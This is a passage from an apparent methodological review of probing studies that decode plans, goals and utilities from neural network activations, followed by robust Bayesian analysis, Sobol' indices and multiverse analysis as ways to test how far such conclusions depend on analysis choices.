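|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
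| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |

A decoder this flexible might work out the route itself from information about the grid in the activations. Arghal and colleagues argue against this because larger decoders would then consistently do better, but the four-layer decoder did worse than the two-layer one after reasoning.

The argument assumes that a larger decoder is always better at solving the task on new grids. With only 3,000 routes to train on, a four-layer decoder could easily overfit, and its accuracy would fall whether it was extracting a plan from the network or computing one itself. By the same logic, the rise from 50.6% to 66.5% with a second layer would count as evidence that the decoder was computing part of the plan, so the results fit both explanations. Sutter and colleagues had already shown how easily a flexible map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't.

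The evidence for longer plans could also come from a decoder that finds only the first move and repeats it. Before reasoning, the two-layer decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing each move at random. But routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose each move has a 70% chance of repeating the one before. A decoder that found the first move 41.5% of the time and simply repeated it would get five moves right in 0.415 × 0.7⁴, or about 10%, of cases. Arghal and colleagues had the decoder predict all ten moves at once so that it couldn't build later moves on earlier guesses, but this doesn't stop it from giving the same answer ten times. The real rate of repetition may be lower than 70%, especially in mazes. A baseline that repeats the first move would show whether repetition explains the result.

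The study also has no comparison with an untrained copy of the model or with a decoder that reads the grid directly. If either did as well, the decoded plan would be weak evidence that the model had planned anything.

### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have run more of these checks on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The network keeps a separate list of 32 numbers for each square of the board.

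They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next be pushed off it, or that no such push would happen. The labels came from what the agent later did. The probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. At the network's second layer, its F1 averaged over the five possible labels was about 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe trained on the square's raw contents.

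The raw baseline is a little unfair because it uses only the contents of one square, while the network has already mixed in information from other squares. Including the surrounding squares raised the baseline to 0.52 and the network's score to 0.95, which is still a large gap. Bush and colleagues also retrained the probes at 50 points early in the agent's training and found that the scores rose as the agent became better at using extra time to think. This partly makes up for the lack of an untrained network for comparison, though the labels changed along with the agent's behaviour and may have been harder to predict at first.

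The choice of label mattered here too. Probes trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than equivalent probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many weights. A researcher who had defined a plan as a list of timed actions might have concluded that this agent didn't plan.

To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it had a short and a long route to the same place. They added the probe's vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to direct the agent towards the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random vectors of similar size. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random vectors. Some interventions also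 improved the agent's play. In another set of levels, which it never solved without extra time to think, they led it to the solution.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested probes on a similar network in difficult standard levels. They changed the activations at one square until the probe gave a chosen output, then measured how often the agent acted accordingly.

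| Probe for | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box was slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but changing either had little effect. The best-case figures count an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions works, which allows for cases where the agent won't push a box into a dead end.

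The two studies got very different results for the agent's own direction, with success rates above 90% in one and 7.1% in the other. Bush and colleagues used purpose-built levels, changed several squares and counted whole levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels, changed one square and counted single moves. Taufeeque's group suspects that the unchanged squares still held the old plan and contradicted the new one. Both studies found that planned box movements affect behaviour, so that conclusion is more robust. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further by examining the weights that pass information between squares, to work out how such a network builds its plan.

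Evidence that an agent plans doesn't show that it has a goal, because an agent that wanted every box on a target could make the same plans as one that had only learned which pushes tend to end a level. A goal would presumably show up in how the agent compares plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one.

### Reading utilities from activations

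Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a goal in language models. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², chosen to fit

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

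where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time.

This formula contains a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, namely that a model tends to choose what it values. The assumption is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it, because the predictions would be the same if every μ changed sign and the model preferred outcomes with lower utility.

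Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance from the model's activations on the text of a single outcome. In larger models, these probes predicted held-out choices almost as well as the utilities fitted without activations. The researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

The probes show that the activations on an outcome's description contain much of the information needed to predict the model's choices. But a model needs to represent how people feel about money and asteroids to understand ordinary text, and that information would predict many of the same choices. Outcomes where the model's choices differ from common opinion would make a better test. Mazeika and colleagues found some candidates in GPT-4o, whose choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. An open model with similarly unusual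 preferences would let researchers check whether the probe predicts the model's choices or popular opinion.

Training one model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly changed its preferences, raising its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because the change came from training on those choices, it doesn't show whether the model used the direction that a probe had found.

### Does the model use the goal that a probe finds?

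Researchers already had reason to doubt that a network uses everything a probe can decode, from the grammar experiments by Ravichander and colleagues and from the deletion tests that Elazar and colleagues called amnesic probing. The equivalent test for goals is to change the decoded goal or plan and see whether this redirects the agent.

Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or goal and required different first moves. Replacing the activations at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did change the move, whether at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

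The successful interventions would probably have worked on any language model, with or without an internal map. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer gives all later tokens the information they would have received from the other grid, so it amounts to changing the prompt. Replacing the activations at every layer for the token before the answer also replaces those at the final layer, which the model uses to calculate its next word.

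The failed attempts are more informative. Some replaced the activations from which the probes had read the map, and the model still made its original move. That copy of the map was evidently not enough to determine the move, although the model could still get the original layout from other tokens and layers. A more direct test would adjust the activations until the probe's output put the goal elsewhere and then see where the model went, as Li and colleagues did with Othello boards.

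A successful intervention can also mislead. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion that arises when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is +1 or −1 depending on the goal, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate would affect the agent's action, but it is 0 on every normal input. A researcher takes one run with activation (−1, 0) and another with (1, 0), and copies across only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The result is

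(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the agent's action may change, even though this coordinate normally never varies and the agent ignores the coordinate that tracks the goal. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the direction represents a goal the agent uses. Copying either coordinate by itself would have had no effect.

The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction for its effect, because in this example the diagonal has the largest effect. The difference of means would give (1, 0), which has no effect, as it should. The Sokoban directions are less likely to have this problem because the researchers trained those probes only to predict.

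A failed intervention may only mean that the researcher picked a poor direction for steering. In the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker, the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. They didn't study goals, so it's unclear which case a goal probe would resemble.

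The effect also depends on how firmly the model favours its original answer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying that they didn't know, the share of such replies rose by 18–44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer. An agent that strongly prefers one option might likewise resist a push along a direction that it does use. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something like this in Sokoban. They could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans, but when they pushed it towards a worse plan and then stopped, it usually found a better one.

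## How far can a conclusion move when the prior changes?

Several findings about beliefs and goals changed when another researcher made a different but reasonable choice. If researchers can write the choice as a prior, they can calculate how much it matters without waiting for someone to try the alternative. Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors, updates each one on the same data, and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of the claim. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field more broadly, as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

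If the range is narrow, anyone whose prior is in the set would reach nearly the same conclusion. The range depends heavily on which priors are in the set. A set that contains every possible prior always gives a range from 0 to 1, because it includes priors that give the claim a probability of 0 or 1.

### Contaminating a prior

A popular set starts from a base prior, π₀, and allows for the possibility that a fraction ε of it is wrong:

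π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here q can be any distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posterior probabilities over the resulting set of priors.

To find the range for a claim A, let m₀ be the average likelihood of the data under π₀ (the model evidence) and let P₀ be the posterior probability of A under π₀. Let q_A be the part of the average likelihood under q that comes from parameter values where A is true, and q_B the part from values where A is false. Bayes' rule then gives

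P(A | data) = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εq_A] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + ε(q_A + q_B)]

Raising q_A increases this fraction and raising q_B lowers it. The worst q for the claim therefore puts all its probability on the value outside A that fits the data best. If L_out is the likelihood there, and L_in is the highest likelihood inside A, the bounds are

lower = (1 − ε)m₀P₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_out]

upper = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εL_in] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_in]

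Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, prove an equivalent result and credit it to Huber in 1973.

Suppose a probe is tested on 100 independent cases, half of them positive, and gets 60 right. Let A be the claim that its true accuracy exceeds 0.5, and let the prior π₀ be uniform over accuracies from 0 to 1. Then m₀, the probability of 60 correct answers averaged over the prior, is 1/101, or 0.0099, and P₀, the posterior probability of A, is about 0.98. The best-fitting accuracy outside A is exactly 0.5, which gives 60 correct answers with probability 0.0108. The best-fitting accuracy inside A is 0.6, which gives 60 correct answers with probability 0.0812.

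| ε | Lowest probability of A | Highest probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | above 0.99 |

The lower bound reaches 0.5 when ε is about 0.47. A person who otherwise shares the base prior would have to put nearly half of their prior probability on the probe doing no better than guessing to think the claim more likely false than true.

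Someone could reasonably have held the worst q in this example before seeing the data, because a probe's accuracy on balanced cases should be exactly 0.5 if the activations contain nothing relevant. Spreading the same 10% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 0.5 would lower the probability only to 0.97, because most of those accuracies make 60 correct answers very unlikely.

The upper bound comes from a q that puts all its probability on 0.6, the probe's observed accuracy. Berger and Berliner also studied choosing the prior in the set that makes the data most probable, which here gives the same q. Choosing a prior this way can therefore mean choosing the one most favourable to the claim.

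With more data, the choice of prior would hardly matter. If the probe were right on 600 of 1,000 cases, the lower bound would stay above 0.5 unless the base prior made up less than about one part in 20 million of the total probability.

However, A is only a claim about decodability, and all the calculations above would be the same if the probe had succeeded by detecting the format of the prompts. Take instead the claim that the probe reads a belief, and suppose that the only rival explanation, that it reads format, predicts exactly the same test results. The likelihoods are then equal and cancel, leaving

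lower = (1 − ε)P₀ and upper = (1 − ε)P₀ + ε

where P₀ is now just the prior probability of the claim. With P₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the range is 0.45 to 0.55 after 100 cases and after a million.

### Which set suits a probe?

Contamination works well for a single number such as accuracy, but badly for the weights of a probe. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe with 4,096 weights to 500 examples and claims that the weight on a certain neuron is positive. Of the many probes that fit every label almost perfectly, at least one will usually have a negative weight on that neuron, and its likelihood is close to 1. Let q put all its probability on that probe. If the base prior gives the labels an average likelihood of 0.8⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, then even an ε of one in a million gives q almost all of the posterior probability, and the lower bound on the probability that the weight is positive is practically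 zero. Choosing a probe with a positive weight instead raises the upper bound to practically 1.

There are several ways to make the set smaller. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* mentions requiring q to be symmetric or to have a single peak.

| Set of priors | What can vary | Best use with probes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric family | A few settings, such as the prior's width | Probe weights | Every prior has the same basic shape |
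| ε-contamination | A fraction ε, in any way | One summary, such as accuracy | Too pessimistic about individual weights |
| Density ratio | The density at each point, by a limited factor | One summary or one setting | The factors multiply across weights |
| Moment constraints | Everything except, for example, the mean | Few, without further limits | Usually far too large |

Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use density ratio classes, which contain every prior whose density fits between a lower and an upper curve before it is rescaled to add up to 1. In the simplest case, the curves are π₀ and kπ₀, and the posterior odds of any claim can change by at most a factor of k in either direction. For the probe with 60 correct answers, k = 2 gives posterior probabilities from 0.95 to 0.99, and the lower bound falls to 0.5 only when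 k reaches about 42. The class excludes the prior of the person who puts 10% on exactly 0.5, because multiplying a smooth prior by a limited factor can't give a single point positive probability.

Conveniently, updating every prior in a density ratio class produces another density ratio class. But Wang and colleagues warn that setting bounds separately for each parameter gives overly wide ranges when there are many parameters. If the prior density of each of 4,096 weights could vary by 1%, their joint prior density could vary by a factor of 1.01⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁷.

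A parametric family is therefore the most practical set of priors for probe weights. Basu, Troffaes and Einbeck (2022) apply such a family to ordinary regression in *A Robust Bayesian Analysis of Variable Selection Under Prior Ignorance*. Their prior for each coefficient mixes a narrow "spike" around zero with a wide "slab", and they let α, the prior probability that the coefficient comes from the slab, vary over an interval. A variable is active if the slab is more probable than the spike for every α in the interval, inactive if it is less probable for every α, and indeterminate otherwise.

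When the variables are uncorrelated and the noise level is known, the calculation for each coefficient is simple:

posterior odds = (Bayes factor) × α/(1 − α)

If α can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the last factor ranges from 0.25 to 4. A variable is active for every α in that range if its Bayes factor is above 4, and inactive for every α if it is below 0.25. Activations are usually correlated, so a researcher would have to estimate the odds for probe weights by sampling. Basu and colleagues provide a method for this.

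The three-way verdict is a good way to report which neurons a probe relies on, but it covers only the settings that the analysis varies. The Bayes factor for the weight discussed earlier fell from 8.6 to 0.90 to 0.09 as its prior became wider. If the slab takes those three widths in turn, the spike is narrow enough to count as zero, and α ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 each time, the same estimate is active, then indeterminate, then inactive. Basu and colleagues fix the width of the slab, but an analysis of a probe should vary it too.

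### Testing small changes

Calculating the full range can be difficult, so many statisticians ask how fast the answer starts to move as the prior changes slightly. For contamination in the direction of a particular q, the rate of change at ε = 0 is

(m_q / m₀) × (Q − P₀)

where m_q is the average likelihood under q and Q is the posterior probability of the claim under q alone. With q at an accuracy of exactly 0.5, this is 1.10 × (0 − 0.98), or about −1.07, so contaminating the prior by 1% lowers the probability by about 0.011.

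The ratio m_q/m₀ is large when the base prior predicted the data badly. Suppose a researcher had expected an accuracy of about 80%, as firmly as if they had already seen about 100 cases (a Beta(80, 20) prior). After 60 correct answers out of 100, they would be almost certain that the probe beats chance, more so than the researcher with the uniform prior. But m₀ is now only 0.0004, the rate of change is about −27, and at ε = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.25 instead of 0.87. Statisticians call this mismatch between prior and data prior-data conflict. Al-Labadi and Evans show something similar for inferences based on the ratio of posterior to prior probability, which are robust when the prior and data agree but may not be when they conflict.

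A local rate can also underestimate the worst case. *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis* (Maroufy and Marriott, 2015) gives an example in which the prior for an unknown mean was a Gaussian centred on 2 and the data were 15 draws from a Gaussian centred on 1. The prior was then varied within a set of priors with the same mean but a somewhat different shape. The worst of these moved the estimate by 1.2 posterior standard deviations. Moving the prior to the edge of the set in the direction that had the largest effect for tiny changes shifted the estimate by only 0.56.

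Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a more automatic check. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior^α

Raising the prior to a power α strengthens it when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1. For a Gaussian prior on probe weights, α = 2 doubles the L2 penalty. If a Gaussian prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the estimate from the data is 5 with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is 4.31. Setting α to 2 moves it to 3.79, and setting α to 0.5 moves it to 4.63. Raising the likelihood to a power is like changing the number of observations.

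Researchers don't have to fit the model again for each α. They take samples from the original posterior and give each one a weight of prior^(α−1), or likelihood^(α−1) when scaling the likelihood. This becomes unreliable if a few samples get most of the weight, so the method includes a warning for that. The rate at which any average changes when the prior's strength doubles is

ln 2 × (posterior covariance of the quantity with the log prior density)

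Kallioinen and colleagues also measure how far the whole posterior moves. They treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard Gaussian, a score of 0.05 corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations per doubling. Comparing the two kinds of sensitivity suggests a cause.

| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
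| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak compared with the prior |

In one of the paper's examples, a regression predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same prior for every coefficient. The check flagged the wrist coefficient, with a score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less in size than waists, so the shared prior was too strong for the wrist coefficient, just as one λ can be too strong for activations that vary little. Adjusting the priors to the scale of each measurement changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86.

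Another example is more troubling for probes. Kallioinen and colleagues used six measurements to distinguish 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeit ones. The weights on all six measurements were sensitive to the prior, and most were barely sensitive to the likelihood, because the measurements separate the two groups perfectly. Doubling all the weights of a perfect classifier makes every correct prediction more confident, which raises the likelihood. Only the prior stops the weights from growing, so no other choice of prior would remove the sensitivity.

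Probes with more weights than training examples are nearly always in this position. Researchers should therefore expect the weights to fail the check, and should apply it to the quantity they intend to report, such as the probability that a particular answer is a lie. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise recommend looking at predictions when a model's parameters are hard to interpret. They also advise against adjusting the prior until the warnings disappear.

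Passing the power-scaling check shows only that raising the prior to a power has little effect on the conclusion. A uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform, so the check would detect no sensitivity in the example with 60 correct answers, even though 10% contamination gave a range of 0.87 to 0.99 there. A Gaussian prior centred on zero also stays centred on zero, so the check can't show what would happen if the prior favoured positive weights.

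### Can a tiny change reverse any conclusion?

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, summarise theorems that seem to threaten Bayesian inference as a whole. They accept that it is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, such as "right" and "wrong". Their theorems apply to continuous data and allow small changes to both the prior over the model's parameters and the probabilities the model assigns to the data.

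In the theorem, a prior is a distribution over possible probability distributions for the data. Two of these data distributions are close in total variation if they give nearly the same probability to every event. The theorem covers every prior that results from moving each data distribution by less than a small distance. (It also holds for the Prokhorov metric, which additionally counts two distributions as close if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other.) Under weak conditions, and if the data are precise enough, the posterior estimate of any quantity can take any value that the original model allowed, depending on which of these priors is used. This is true however small the permitted distance and however many observations there are.

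Moment constraints have the same problem. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) considers estimating the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. Even if all the priors in the set agree on the first thousand moments of that distribution, the lowest and highest posterior estimates approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise.

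Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, show how this happens in a model with one parameter, θ, the mean of a bell-like distribution between 0 and 1. Four observations, at 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, give a posterior mean for θ of 0.26. They then change the model so that, for every θ below 0.99, the density is zero in a tiny gap around each observation. The gaps can be narrow enough to make almost no difference in total variation. But the observed data are now impossible unless θ is at least 0.99, so the posterior mean must be at least 0.99. Under the original model with θ = 0.99, the probability that all four observations would be 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸.

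Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody would use such a model, because no one could know where to put the gaps before seeing the data. In a review of a companion paper, *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, Evans argues that the set of priors may be too large to be informative. He adds that real measurements have limited precision, so any actual statistical problem is finite.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that in robust Bayesian analysis the worst prior always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the entire method. They also deny that the bad priors are isolated oddities. In one example, the highest prior estimate of a certain probability is 0.5, and the priors in the set may disagree about the probability of each observation by up to a factor γ from a reference value. With very precise data, the highest posterior estimate is

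1 / (1 + γ⁻²ⁿ)

after n observations. At γ = 1.01, a tolerance of 1%, this is 0.88 for 100 observations and above 0.9999 for 500, whatever the observations are. If γ is exactly 1, the estimate can't move at all, but then nobody can learn anything from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness pull against each other. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered these challenges to Bayesian inference still unanswered.

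The reply is right that dependence on the data can't be the test. A better test is whether someone could have held the prior before seeing the data. The worst q for the probe's accuracy passes, because "this probe is only guessing" is a familiar hypothesis, but a model with gaps at the four observed values fails. The theorems are therefore a good reason not to define a set of priors by total variation or by a few moments, but they don't justify giving up on sets of priors that people might really hold.

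Evans's point about finite precision helps less with activations than it might seem. A computer stores each coordinate with perhaps 16 bits, but an activation with 4,096 coordinates still has so many possible values that a gap around each observed one would hardly change the total. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, an update on the work, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) accept that robustness returns if the data are coarse enough, though less can then be learned. The accuracy example is safe because recording each test case only as "right" or "wrong" makes the data extremely coarse. A Bayesian model of the activations themselves would need more care.

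Some sensitivity to small changes in the prior is desirable. Owhadi and colleagues point out that no amount of data can lead to the truth if the prior excludes it, while adding a tiny amount of probability near the truth can be enough to reach it eventually. In the example of two coordinates with matching signs, a prior that allows only linear probes will never lead to the conclusion that the property is decodable. Suppose the prior instead gives a probability of 0.001 to a probe that uses the product of the coordinates and predicts every label with certainty. After 20 correctly predicted examples, with all four sign combinations equally common, that probe is favoured by odds of at least 1,000 to 1. The two priors differ by only a thousandth but lead to opposite conclusions, so it is sensible to avoid giving zero probability to a probe class that might be right.

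### What should a researcher do with a wide range?

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book on imprecise probability is a standard work, argued that a wide interval is the correct report when evidence is weak, rather than a failure to give a single answer. On this view, the set of priors directly represents how little a person knows, and is not just a list of candidates for one true prior. The lower probability is the most the person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, the upper probability is the least they would sell one for, and at prices in between they would do neither.

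A range of priors works well for claims about belief. Suppose informed people's prior probabilities that a probe reads belief run from 0.1 to 0.9. If a test would give the same results whether the probe reads belief or format, the range stays at 0.1 to 0.9, however high the probe's score. If the result is instead 20 times more likely when the probe reads belief, the range moves to 0.69 to 0.99. A single prior of 0.5 would hide this difference, because the first test would leave a posterior of 0.5, which readers could mistake for well-supported evidence that the two explanations are equally likely.

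Using an interval to make a decision adds another source of disagreement, which is how bad each possible outcome would be. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, consider how high to build a dam when the costs of construction and flooding are only roughly known. After 100 observations of peak water levels, the best height ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 metres, depending on the cost function. More observations would hardly narrow this range, because the cost functions would give different best heights even if everyone knew the true distribution of floods. Similarly, two companies could agree about a lie detector's error rates but disagree about whether to use it, if they differ on how much worse a missed lie is than a false alarm.

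No published study of neural network probes appears to report the lowest and highest posterior probability of a finding across a set of priors. The closest work changes the strength of a prior within one family. Labarta and colleagues varied the penalty, as did Ledneva and colleagues, but both reported performance scores rather than probabilities of a claim. Immer and colleagues calculated the evidence but kept only the prior width that maximised it. Using contamination, density ratios or power-scaling on probes is therefore still a proposal.

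The contamination bounds for accuracy would be the easiest to start with. They require only the number of test cases, the number the probe got right and a base prior, so readers could calculate them for many published results without access to the model. Bounds for a claim about belief or goals would be harder to calculate, because someone would first have to specify how likely the results are under each rival explanation.

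## Which analysis choices drive a conclusion?

Robust Bayesian analysis works best when a researcher can express the disputed choice as a prior. Many choices in a probing study, such as the layer, the labels or the metric, are easier to vary directly. The researcher usually starts from one specification, changes one choice at a time, and reruns the analysis to see whether the conclusion holds.

Changing one analysis choice at a time can miss how the choices interact, as the Othello results of Nanda and colleagues show. If a researcher starts with a two-layer probe and the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", switching only to a linear probe gives an error rate of 0.4%, and switching only to colour labels gives 1.3%. Either change alone looks harmless, but together they raise the error rate to 25.0%.

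With eight choices and three options for each, there are 6,561 specifications, and changing one choice at a time reaches only 17 of them. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about continuous settings. If ten settings can each vary between two limits, the combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Moving one setting at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside, which has only 0.25% of the cube's volume. Saltelli and colleagues found that many published analyses fail to explore their settings properly. They suspect researchers like the one-at-a-time method because it is easy to interpret and because a full exploration might give an inconveniently wide range of results.

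### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each choice when all the choices vary together. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes them as the recommended practice in sensitivity analysis. Let y be the result, such as an AUROC, and let x_i be one of the choices. The first-order index is

S_i = Var[ E(y | x_i) ] / Var(y)

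To calculate it, the researcher averages the result over all the other choices, separately for each option of x_i, and measures how much these averages vary. The total index is

T_i = E[ Var(y | every choice except x_i) ] / Var(y)

Here the researcher holds the other choices fixed, measures how much the result varies with x_i, and averages this over all settings of the others. The difference T_i − S_i is the share of variance that comes from interactions between x_i and other choices.

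Suppose a researcher tries two layers and two prompt wordings and gets these AUROCs.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Layer 40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The average AUROC is 0.75 for each layer and each wording, so both first-order indices are 0. But with the wording fixed, changing the layer moves the AUROC between 0.60 and 0.90. That accounts for all of the variance (0.0225), so the total index for the layer is 1, and so is the total index for the wording, by the same reasoning. The total indices add up to 2 because each includes the same interaction.

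The table of error rates for Othello is missing one combination, a two-layer probe with the labels "mine" and "yours". If that probe's error rate is also 0.4%, the first-order indices are 0.32 for the probe class and 0.37 for the labels, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.32.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) calculates these indices for choices between discrete options. One example is the disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, which other researchers had tested with 1,728 combinations of seven choices. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had almost no effect on average, but it had the third-largest total effect. A common shortcut is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, then rank the choices by their coefficients. Without interaction terms, that method ranked the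 logarithm last.

Missing interactions may also explain why analysis choices seemed to account for so little of the disagreement in a social science study. Breznau and colleagues gave many teams the same data and question, and the teams reached different answers. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the choices that Breznau and colleagues identified explained only 2.6% of the variance. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a later analysis of the study that used Sobol' indices and attributed most of the variation to interactions.

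If there are too many combinations to run, researchers can estimate the indices from a sample. A widely used design described in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) needs N(p + 2) runs, where p is the number of choices and N is the sample size. With eight choices and N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs, which is practical for small probes on saved activations but not if each run requires training a new language model. For choices that are continuous or take a lot of compute to test, *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) fits a statistical model to some of the results and uses it to choose which settings to try next.

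The indices depend on which options the researcher includes. If all the wordings are close paraphrases, wording will seem unimportant. Noël's variance shares for prompt wordings, which come from a related calculation, have the same limitation. The indices also measure typical effects, which can hide rare failures. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial example with twelve yes-or-no choices, one of which lowered accuracy by 0.30, but only when six others were all set to "yes". This affected 32 of the 4,096 specifications. That choice ranked last by average variance but first by the largest change each choice could cause. Anyone relying on a lie detector should probably look at both rankings.

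### From extreme bounds to specification curves

Economists and psychologists faced this problem long before anyone probed a language model. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis for regressions where it is unclear which variables to include. The researcher tries the possible combinations and reports the smallest and largest estimates of the coefficient of interest. Robust Bayesian analysis similarly gives a range of posterior probabilities, but it varies the priors instead of the regressions. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) point out in *IPMAN* that Leamer was not interested in which specifications produced which estimates.

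Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016, which means running an analysis under every reasonable specification and reporting all the results. They applied it to a published study of fertility, relationship status and women's political attitudes, using up to 210 specifications, and chose not to reduce the results to one number.

Simonsohn and colleagues added the specification curve in 2020. It shows the estimates in order of size and marks below each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see whether, for instance, all the large estimates come from analyses that keep the outliers. To test the whole set, the researcher removes any real effect, for example by shuffling the key variable, reruns every specification, and compares the new curves with the original. This applies the idea of a null model for a probe to all the specifications at once.

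Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, consider a different set, which contains every model in a class whose loss is within a small amount ε of a reference model's. They define a model's reliance on a variable as

reliance = (loss after scrambling the variable) / (ordinary loss)

A value of 1 means the model doesn't depend on the variable. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the set.

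Suppose two coordinates of an activation are exact copies, and the best linear probe leaves 20% of the label's variance unexplained. A probe that uses only the first copy has a squared error of 0.2, which rises to 1.8 when the researcher scrambles that copy, so its reliance on the copy, the ratio of the two errors, is 9. A probe that uses only the second copy predicts just as well, but its reliance on the first is 1. If neither weight can be negative, reliance on the first copy ranges from 1 to 9 among equally accurate probes, and a researcher who fitted only one of them could report either extreme. If negative weights are allowed, the range has no upper limit, because a probe can put a huge positive weight on the first copy and cancel most of it with a negative weight on the second. The result then depends again on regularisation, which sets how strictly the weights are limited.

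Fisher and colleagues also define a version of the measure that scrambles a variable only among cases that match on the other variables. In this example, this version equals 1 for every probe because the two copies contain the same information. They give ways to calculate model class reliance for linear models, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

| Method | Question about a probe |
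|---|---|
| Sobol' indices | How much of the variation in AUROC comes from the layer, alone and combined with other choices? |
| Extreme bounds | What are the lowest and highest AUROCs that any reasonable specification gives? |
| Multiverse analysis | What does every reasonable specification give? |
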